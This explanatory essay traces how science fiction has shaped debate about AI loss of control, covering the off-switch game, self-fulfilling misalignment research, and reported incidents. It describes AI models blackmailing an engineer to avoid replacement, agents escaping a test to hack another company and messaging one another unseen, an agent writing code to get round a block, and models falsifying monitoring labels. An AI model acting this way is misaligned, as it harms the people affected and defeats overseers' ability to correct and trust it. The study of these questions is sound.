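Depp's character, Will Caster, is an AI researcher. After opponents of AI fatally wound him, his wife copies his mind into a computer and connects it to the internet. The computer builds a laboratory in the desert and heals sick people, whom it can then control. The government and the opponents of AI stop it with a virus that also brings down the internet and much of the electricity supply.

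A first version of the scientists' article, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), appeared in the *Huffington Post* when the film opened in April. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published another version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Independent* on 1 May. They wrote that dismissing superintelligent machines could be "our worst mistake in history". They took self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri as signs of rapid progress. They also argued that no physical law prevents people from arranging particles into something that computes better than a brain.

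Such a machine might then repeatedly improve its own design. Hawking and colleagues cited I. J. Good's 1965 paper and Vernor Vinge's term "singularity" for this step, and noted that Depp's character calls it "transcendence". They warned that events might not happen as they do in the film. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could control it.

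The point about physics shows that superhuman machines are possible, but not when anyone will build one. To convey urgency, the authors argued that if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on, yet this was roughly how they were treating AI. The comparison assumes that the machines are definitely coming, which many sceptics doubted. A fairer comparison would have been a faint signal that some astronomers took for a spaceship and others for noise. Such a signal would still have justified paying some people to investigate, and the authors were mainly asking for more research.

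They named four non-profit institutes as the main ones doing serious work on the subject. Moss (2014) reported on a Cambridge University website that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all advisers to one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The biographical notes in the *Independent* do not mention this. The connection doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers might have wanted to know about it.

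The film's influence on the article's timing and title is documented, but the argument does not depend on the film, because its main idea came from Good.

Some readers immediately connected the article with older films. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* summarised it for engineers, then quoted a film critic who associated *Transcendence* with the "culture of technophobia" behind *2001*. The Electronic Design writer had not seen *Transcendence*. A blogger repeated the scientists' warning under the headline *We should take Skynet seriously*, although the scientists had not mentioned Skynet.

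### The case against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had been complaining for years about people treating a story's events as data about what real machines would do. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461) traces his name for this habit to a talk he gave in 2003. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky called it a fallacy and wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

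His first reason was that writers choose plots for drama. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but a film about it would be dull. Anyone drawing conclusions from films would therefore be using a very unrepresentative sample.

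Yudkowsky argued that correcting for the taste for drama would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. He illustrated this with a parody in which a space hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and then hundreds of other details. If a story contained ten independent claims about the future, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about one in nine. Yet a short label such as "the *Matrix* scenario" makes all the claims in a story sound like a single idea.

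He also thought that people who begin with a film skip most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities. Picking one possibility out of about a million takes twenty yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the number left, so it takes eighteen answers just to get down to four. Someone who opens by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped those eighteen, and the discussion turns to whether people would win a war with machines rather than why anyone expects one.

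Yudkowsky thought people treated *Terminator 2* more like a piece of foreign history and wondered whether the same thing might happen here. He did not accuse them of believing what they saw, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when Skynet becomes self-aware in the film.

Yudkowsky had caught himself doing something similar. Somebody in a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent cited a character from Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who had such a connection but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fact about someone who did not exist. He concluded that the character was evidence only of Vinge's choices as a writer, which might or might not reflect what Vinge really expected to happen.

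The essay's logical argument is stronger than its psychological one. Yudkowsky suggested that if glimpsing a single word can affect people's estimates of probability, a two-hour film must do much more damage, but he described no experiment with films. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young later found that reminding people of killer robots in films had no significant effect on the opinions of their sample as a whole. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research in English up to 2025, concludes that the effects of such stories are complex and depend heavily on context. Generalising from a story is still a mistake, but it may be less common than Yudkowsky thought.

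### What a story can show

The essay annoyed people who thought science fiction was a reasonable way to think about the future. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post, quotes a reader's complaint that some "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as irrational, and assumes the reader meant Yudkowsky, among others. The complaint overstates Yudkowsky's position, since he accepted that a careful author's choices might provide a little evidence.

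A better defence is that stories show what is possible, and other people can estimate how likely it is. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, takes roughly this view in *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (2022), which describes fiction as providing models of possible futures that people can explore in detail.

This defence works well against someone who says a thing cannot happen. A viewer who assumed that only a frightened machine would resist being switched off could learn otherwise from the film *2001*, where HAL has a reason to resist even if it feels nothing. The viewer need not think a real HAL is likely. But a film can make something impossible just as convincing. The time travel in *The Terminator* is as coherent to watch as the parts about computers. Viewers still have to check each step of the argument for themselves, and once they have, they could make it without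 the film.

The defence works less well as a way of deciding which dangers to study. There are far more possibilities than anyone has time to consider, so it matters how people choose among them. Even if every danger on a list drawn from films were a real possibility, the list would still be badly distorted, because it would include plenty of rebellions and very few cases of people passively ceding control.

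### What AI researchers read

Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading for *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study that looked for evidence of how stories affect the people who build AI. They concluded that literature plays a part in what people research, why they enter the field, how they form communities, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine the social effects of what they make.

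Most of the influences in Dillon's account are modest. One researcher said William Gibson's *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it had not given them their ideas. Another had wanted to work in robotics because of Isaac Asimov's stories, and a third thought Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. A major research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and another science fiction writer, Iain M. Banks, which one researcher took as a hint that she ought to read them. Dillon thought this shared reading could bring researchers together but might also exclude people who had read other things.

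Several people said they had to deal with films such as *The Terminator* when they spoke to the public. They used the films as examples, or as a starting point for explaining why real research was nothing like them. So researchers can know a story well, and talk about it regularly, because they disagree with it.

Dillon also warns that claims of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a magazine, not in a story, as is widely believed. She does accept that his fiction led Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying unsuccessfully to design a space elevator.

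Twenty people in one country are too few to show how common these influences are, and they were describing influences on themselves, which people often misjudge. None of Dillon's examples is of a researcher who began working on the control of machines because of a novel. She and Schaffer-Goddard did not compare researchers who read science fiction with those who don't, so their study cannot show whether the genre has biased the field. The study is good evidence that stories are part of researchers' working lives, but only weak evidence that they have shaped thinking about loss of control.

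### A machine that wants to fetch the coffee

To discuss loss of control without a film villain, researchers had to explain why a machine with no malice would cause trouble. In 2003, Bostrom had imagined such a machine, whose only goal was to make paper clips. It had no use for people, and it turned the earth into factories for making more paper clips.

The paper-clip machine is as fictional as HAL, so it is no better as evidence. But its only trait is its goal, so a reader can check whether the disaster follows from that goal. HAL has a voice, a secret and perhaps a nervous breakdown, which makes it harder to tell which of these causes the murders.

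Researchers used the same kind of machine to explain resistance to shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) answers the claim that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. The claim comes from a 2015 interview with "Facebook's artificial intelligence expert"; Yann LeCun ran the company's AI research at the time. It is a good objection to Skynet, because the first film never explains why Skynet wants to survive. But Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that most goals give a machine a reason to stay on. Russell, who co-wrote both *The Off-Switch Game* and the *Transcendence* article, had made the same point by joking that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

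In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues formally described the shutdown problem, which is how to adjust a machine's goals so that it lets people switch it off but otherwise behaves as before. An obvious method is to reward the machine for being off. If the reward is too small, the machine will prefer to disable the switch, and if it is too large, the machine will switch itself off and do no work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best result Soares's group found was a machine indifferent between staying on and being switched off. That is not very reassuring, since an indifferent machine has no reason to protect its off switch either.

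### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead proposed a machine designed to do what is best for a person while allowing for the possibility that it is wrong about what that is. It would treat the person's use of the off switch as information about what is best.

Their game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth zero to the human, and the action may be worth more or less.

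Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the human and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −20. It compares its options:

- **Act immediately:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait for a human who always judges correctly:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. The gain from waiting is always the smaller of two amounts: the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off (6 here) and the expected harm it would risk by acting without permission (8).

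If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. Even a small chance that the human will press the switch by mistake then gives the robot a reason to disable it.

Human mistakes matter in the other cases too. The last column below shows how often the human must be right for waiting to be the robot's best choice, assuming she judges good and bad actions equally reliably.

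| Probability that the action is worth +10 rather than −20 | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | How often the human must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | More than 57% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | More than 82% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | More than 98% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Always, and even then waiting gains nothing |

A confident robot will therefore defer only to a nearly infallible person. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong would not let an adult engineer switch it off either.

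They modelled human error differently from the table, assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both assumptions "typically not realistic" and works out how the robot would behave without them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty about what people want makes a robot less valuable, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful action to propose, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Vinge had claimed in 1993 that safety rules would make machines less capable. The game gives a precise version of that worry, though it doesn't show how large the loss would be in a real product.

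The result depends most on the robot wanting what is good for the human. In 1959, Good had asked for much the same thing, and the game doesn't show how engineers could achieve it. A robot uncertain about the best way to make paper clips would have no reason to ask anyone's permission.

The human must also understand what the robot proposes, and must be its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if the robot could learn her wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. A robot that keeps learning poses a related problem, because the more it finds out about her wishes, the less it gains by deferring to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a discussion of this "problem of fully updated deference".

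HAL fails nearly all of these conditions. It is very sure of itself and has a low opinion of the people who can switch it off, who cannot judge its actions properly because it is hiding the mission's purpose from them. More doubt might have made HAL hesitate, but only if the doubt was about what the astronauts wanted, because doubt about how best to complete the mission would have left it with the same reason to stay on.

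Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite no fiction. Their thirteen references include work by economists and AI researchers, as well as Alan Turing's 1951 radio talk. They mention "150-plus years of debate" about misbehaving AI, which would reach back roughly to Samuel Butler's 1863 letter, though they don't name him. On this evidence, the game's most direct precursor is Turing's remark about turning off the power, which they treat as a suggestion for controlling machines, although he had not meant it as one.

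### Science fiction and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that can carry out many steps without supervision, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards relaxed, and the models seem to have been looking for information that would improve their results. Critics who call loss of control science fiction may mean that nothing like it has happened. That was a fair point before this incident, when researchers had mostly thought experiments and laboratory tests, but it is now much harder to maintain.

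OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their own analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only one week of events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that they found about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to be in contact had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller incidents of their own.

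Journalists turned to films at once. WTOP News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) compared the escape with HAL's lip-reading and with the velociraptors that learn to open doors in *Jurassic Park*, but assured readers that Skynet was "not at hand". In a *Guardian* opinion piece, reposted in SoylentNews' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents are a Wake-up Call*, the writer said the models were "not evil Terminators" and found the event chilling because it was so banal. Even people who rejected the comparison felt they had to make it first, a habit Yudkowsky had complained about in 2007.

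Several experts objected to the word "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who said that the agent did what it was asked to do and cheated to do it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that talk of "loss of human control" confuses autonomy with a badly specified reward. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and says that stories about machines with intentions let the company avoid responsibility while making its products seem powerful.

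Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that the AI was, in a sense, only doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but that this is no reason to deny that it went rogue. Norbert Wiener would probably have agreed with both sides. In 1960 he warned about machines that pursue the goal people gave them in ways nobody wanted, which is the same fault Khlaaf calls a badly specified reward. The two sides differ mainly over whom to blame. Khlaaf's concern about blame is reasonable, because "the AI went rogue" is a convenient thing for a company to say. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own account supports part of her case, since the company admits in it that it missed several earlier signs.

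John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more dismissive. He told the Hindustan Times, in *Primarily a PR story*, that OpenAI had been advertising its technology as dangerous since 2019 to make it look worth investing in. OpenAI does have that motive, but it did not invent the break-in, which Hugging Face reported on 16 July, before OpenAI said its models were involved. *Going rogue*, a blog post, complains that some people were so sure AI could not act outside its users' intentions that they preferred to believe the whole story was a lie. Thickstun, by contrast, accepted that the models could break into computers and pointed out that the same skill would help defenders.

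Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. Its staff could not reliably direct the agents during the attack, which probably meets the European Union's definition. The incident does not meet the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people contained the attack without extreme cost.

The off-switch game assumes that the machine tells a person what it intends and waits for an answer. In July, the agents worked for a whole weekend, apparently without anyone at OpenAI noticing. As Wiener had pointed out, an off switch is of little use to people who don't know they should press it. The published accounts contain little that resembles HAL's fight for survival. CBS News reports that some agents urged others to accept "permadeath" for the good of the group. This fits the idea that a machine values its own survival only as a means to a goal, though the agents'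 words are uncertain evidence of why they acted as they did.

Critics can still dismiss predictions of a superintelligent machine taking over the world as science fiction. The incidents provide much less evidence about such a takeover, because these agents were pursuing a test score and people stopped them. In *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment*, Soares, who had worked on the shutdown problem in 2015, told KIRO 7 that the attack was a "warning shot" and a reason not to make AI any smarter. His conclusion assumes that more capable systems will behave the same way and be harder to stop. That is plausible, but one attack by one company's models cannot establish it.

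The attack also does not show that film-makers were right. Writers and directors have described so many computers escaping in so many ways since the 1960s that at least one story was bound to resemble the first real case. WTOP News writes that James Cameron's screenplay now looks more like a forecast, but his film also depicts a self-aware defence network, a nuclear war and a robot from 2029, and the events of July made none of these more likely.

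## AI takeover stories in the training data of language models

Stories about runaway computers may also influence machines directly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text, which include plot summaries of *The Terminator*, arguments about HAL, and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers. Some researchers suspect that models behave badly partly because they have learned from so many descriptions of AI behaving badly. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model acts against what its makers intended. Yudkowsky complained that people treated stories as evidence of what real machines would do, but if this hypothesis is right, stories can also help cause that behavior.

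### How a story could affect a model

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in text from the internet, books and other sources. To predict a story about a computer well, the model has to pick up how computers in stories usually behave.
2. The model may apply what it has picked up in new settings. After training on many statements that AI systems resist being switched off, it may resist too, even if nobody trained it to.
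3. In post-training, the developers teach the model to act as a helpful assistant and tell it that it is an AI. Everything it has learned about AI now describes the character it is playing.
4. In a situation that post-training did not cover, the model falls back on the earlier pattern. If somebody threatens to switch it off, the most predictable next line may be one in which the AI fights back.

Companies build chatbots by pretraining a language model on text and then post-training it. It is less certain that the model applies general statements about AI to itself, or that it often encounters situations its post-training did not cover.

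A language model could imitate HAL without having feelings or a lasting goal, such as a mission to protect. Imitation could also produce good behaviour, since the internet contains stories about helpful machines like R2-D2 as well as hostile ones like Skynet.

### Turner's essay and Amodei's

The name comes from Alex Turner's essay "Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models", published on 1 March 2025. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

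There was some evidence that stories about AI misbehaving could make a language model misbehave. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an experiment that Hu and colleagues ran in 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave Claude extra training on one of two sets of invented articles. One set described Claude as never cheating to get a high score, and the other described it as cheating constantly. Claude cheated more on a difficult task after training on the second set. But even simple post-training removed most of the effect, and the researchers had concentrated the articles in a short burst of training, whereas stories on the internet are scattered among other text.

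In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the idea in "The Adolescence of Technology", a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage. Amodei wrote that models learn from many science fiction stories in which AI rebels, and that these stories might shape models' expectations about their own behaviour and so cause them to rebel. He listed other possible causes too. A model might take a moral idea to extremes and decide to exterminate people because they eat animals. Or it might conclude that it was in a video game that it could win only by defeating everybody else, which is close to the mistake the computer makes in *WarGames*. The essay is good evidence that the head of a leading AI company took the influence of science fiction on models seriously, but the passage doesn't test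 any of these possibilities.

### Training models on good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues report what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They trained several language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), making it much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

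The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most of the text about AI, along with text about menacing non-human minds such as HAL, which cut the pretraining text by about 9 per cent. They trained other models on ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems faced important decisions and chose either well or badly. They used existing language models to write almost 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

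They then asked each model 4,174 questions with a choice between two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents about the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the researchers gave the models identical post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

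| Text about AI in the training data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad AI added only at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Good AI added only at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

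Random guessing would pick the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent took the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. There was no rise on the other questions. The models trained on documents about the bad AI only at the end of pretraining are better evidence that such text can do harm, because they chose the bad action much more often than chance, even in situations the documents did not cover. But the invented documents made up half of the last billion tokens these models were trained on, a higher concentration than film plots reach in any real model's training data.

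Removing the text about AI lowered the rate from 45 to 31 per cent. This is a closer test of what happens in practice, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have made this small model somewhat worse.

After post-training, the model with most text about AI removed and the model with documents about bad AI added throughout both behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. If frightening text simply made models worse, adding more of it should not have helped. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. They also report that the effect of the bad documents had begun to fall during the last stage of pretraining, and they could not explain why.

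The good documents had a much larger effect, and it lasted, but much of this may be because they described the same kinds of decision as the questions. Better post-training may also achieve as much. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the bad action about 8 per cent of the time without training on any of these documents.

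The study has other limits, most of which Tice and colleagues point out. Its multiple-choice tests show only which action a model selects, and models this small could not carry out a complicated deception anyway. The post-training left out the reward-based training in reasoning that leading companies now use. The researchers could afford to train each model only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance between runs. Adding text about well-behaved AI also reduced the models' average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

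Models that developers train on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes start behaving badly in general. In one experiment, the researchers found that learning about good AI beforehand did not prevent this.

### Fiction or research papers?

The hypothesis applies equally to non-fiction about the dangers of AI, although people who discuss it usually talk about science fiction. Non-fiction could even be worse, because researchers have written in detail about how a machine might behave well during a test in order to misbehave later, which films seldom explain.

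Fiction and nonfiction are also hard to separate. Tice and colleagues took some of their questions from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which an AI called Agent-4 tries to make its successor loyal to itself. The forecast is a serious prediction written as a story, and a model could learn the same pattern from it whether it is classified as fiction or nonfiction.

The main experiments also do not separate the effect of science fiction from that of other writing about AI. Filtering by blocked terms removed text about HAL along with ordinary articles about AI, so the improvement cannot be attributed specifically to removing HAL. The invented documents mixed science fiction with research papers and news.

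Tice and colleagues also tested fiction about benevolent characters by itself. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a loyal artificial companion. A second collection contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the documents about AI making important decisions. The researchers suggest that too much of the stories' text is plot and scenery, or that small models cannot apply a lesson from an everyday adventure to a decision about deceiving their developers.

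The stories about the invented being seemed to help when the researchers told the model that it was that being. This fits the idea that a model follows the pattern for whatever character it is playing. But the researchers had also removed most text about AI from that model's training data, while the model they compared it with still had that text, so the stories may not explain all of the improvement.

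Neither Tice and colleagues nor Anthropic compared a model trained on fiction about menacing AI with one trained on an equal amount of non-fiction about it, so their work does not show whether novelists' or researchers' writing does more harm.

### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known example of a model behaving like a fictional computer comes from a test of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic reported in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails. It learned from them that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer left it running. Anthropic later ran similar tests on models from many developers and found that some of these models also resorted to blackmail. Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent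 of trials.

Claude's discovery of the plan in the emails resembles HAL's lip-reading, though the resemblance alone does not show that fiction influenced Claude. A year later, Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came originally from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog, added that he had raised the same possibility in a newspaper column and received mostly hostile responses.

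*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, is more specific about fiction but less certain. It says that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports both versions. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, omits the "most likely".

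The headlines also leave out that Anthropic had failed to train Claude to act differently, even if novelists supplied the bad example. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations and included no examples in which the model could use tools such as email. In their view, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining.

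### How good is Anthropic's evidence?

Anthropic supports its explanation with several experiments. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than it had improved the model's idea of AI in general.

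The researchers also trained models on new stories about AI characters who follow the company's "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Many of the stories showed characters setting boundaries or keeping calm in difficult conversations, and described their thoughts. The stories did not mention blackmail, but the models misbehaved less often in later tests. In the largest experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

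This shows that good stories can help, but it is weak evidence that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. Training without stories also worked very well. Anthropic taught Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, and 3 million tokens of this advice improved its behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. To show that science fiction was the source, Anthropic would have had to remove it from the pretraining text and see whether the blackmail stopped, which it did not report doing.

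Stories worked for Anthropic but failed in Tice's study. Anthropic used more capable models, wrote stories that explain why a character acts well, and got its best results by combining them with other documents. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories matter, and that any collection about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

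Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a version for general readers, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. This may not mean the problem is fixed, because the company had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and its researchers warn that such training can hide a problem without fixing it. Later models may also have learned about the test from the many published accounts of it, and could recognise it.

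### Other reasons for the blackmail

The rival explanations do not require science fiction. One is that developers reward models for succeeding at tasks, and so teach them to succeed by any means available. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. AI Futures Project describes an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after its users had told it not to. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get round the block, then tried to persuade people to edit the file for it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also seem to have been trying to get a better test result. Few films show computers cheating on tests, so imitation of films is a poor explanation for this behaviour.

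Rewards explain the blackmail less well, since it is not obvious what score blackmail would have improved. Anthropic concluded that rewards were not the main cause. When it ran a smaller version of its post-training, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly. But that version concentrated on safety training, so the experiment could not rule out that rewards for other work, such as programming, had taught Claude to treat anyone in its way as an obstacle.

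The design of the test may also have made blackmail more likely. The testers gave the model a secret, a threat and very little time. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make an impression on them. A scenario that people find dramatic is likely to resemble drama in the training text. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail somebody at a real company, but stories could still have influenced it, because a model that continues a dramatic plot is imitating stories too. Those stories need not be about AI, since human characters also blackmail people who threaten their jobs. Running the test with a human employee in the AI's place would help to show which stories matter.

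Stephen Omohundro's argument that most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being shut down may also apply here. In one version of the test, the model had the goal of serving American interests, and it wrote that it had to act because being decommissioned would stop it from serving them. This repeats Russell's joke about fetching the coffee almost word for word. But the model had presumably learned from many articles that make the same argument, so its words could be real reasoning towards a goal or a good imitation of those articles.

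Engineers have a practical reason to find out whether the model was imitating its training text or reasoning from its goal. If it was imitating, changing that text should make it safer, but if it was reasoning, a more capable model could reach the same conclusion without having read it. The tests of small models can't settle this, because those models are not capable enough to pursue a goal for long.

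AI Futures Project argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and will matter even more as companies spend more of their computing power on it. It cites the Claude 4 models as evidence, since they mostly behave like helpful assistants and not like the Terminator. The example is awkward because Opus 4 belongs to that family. But both observations make sense if post-training controls a model's behaviour in the situations it covers and pretraining matters in other situations. A reader makes much the same point in a comment below the article. AI Futures Project also has a stake in the question, since people had told it to stop publishing scenarios like *AI 2027* in case training on them made them come true.

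Models have continued to misbehave since Anthropic changed its training. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. Sabotage has many precedents in science fiction, but coaching a whistleblower does not resemble the behaviour of hostile computers such as Skynet in the Terminator films.

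### Stories written for machines

If the training text is part of the problem, developers could remove the harmful parts. Turner discussed this option, along with labelling such text or limiting its effect on a model. But a model that has learned nothing about AI deceiving people may be less able to recognise deception. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Their good documents often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, and a developer who deleted every mention of harm would have to delete these too. They still thought it might be worth removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning.

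Other people have started writing stories for language models to train on. A group called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI. These stories do not need human readers, unlike the hopeful fiction written for competitions that the Future of Life Institute sponsors. Cowen says more broadly that a positive view of the world has never benefited society more.

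Cowen's advice would be harmful if it discouraged people from publishing warnings, because researchers need to discuss how AI might deceive people in order to prevent it. AI Futures Project replies that one more scenario adds very little to the existing text, and that if the danger proves real, companies can remove such scenarios from their training data without asking everybody to stop writing. Leaving the filtering to companies seems better, since nobody can edit the internet.

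AI Futures Project also compares relying on stories to being locked in a self-driving car that chooses its destination from everything humans have written, and begging people never to mention Death Valley. The comparison also applies to stories about well-behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on documents about Claude's values, a model answered differently when asked about Claude's views than when asked about its own. It had learned to describe a well-behaved AI but did not fully apply the description to itself.
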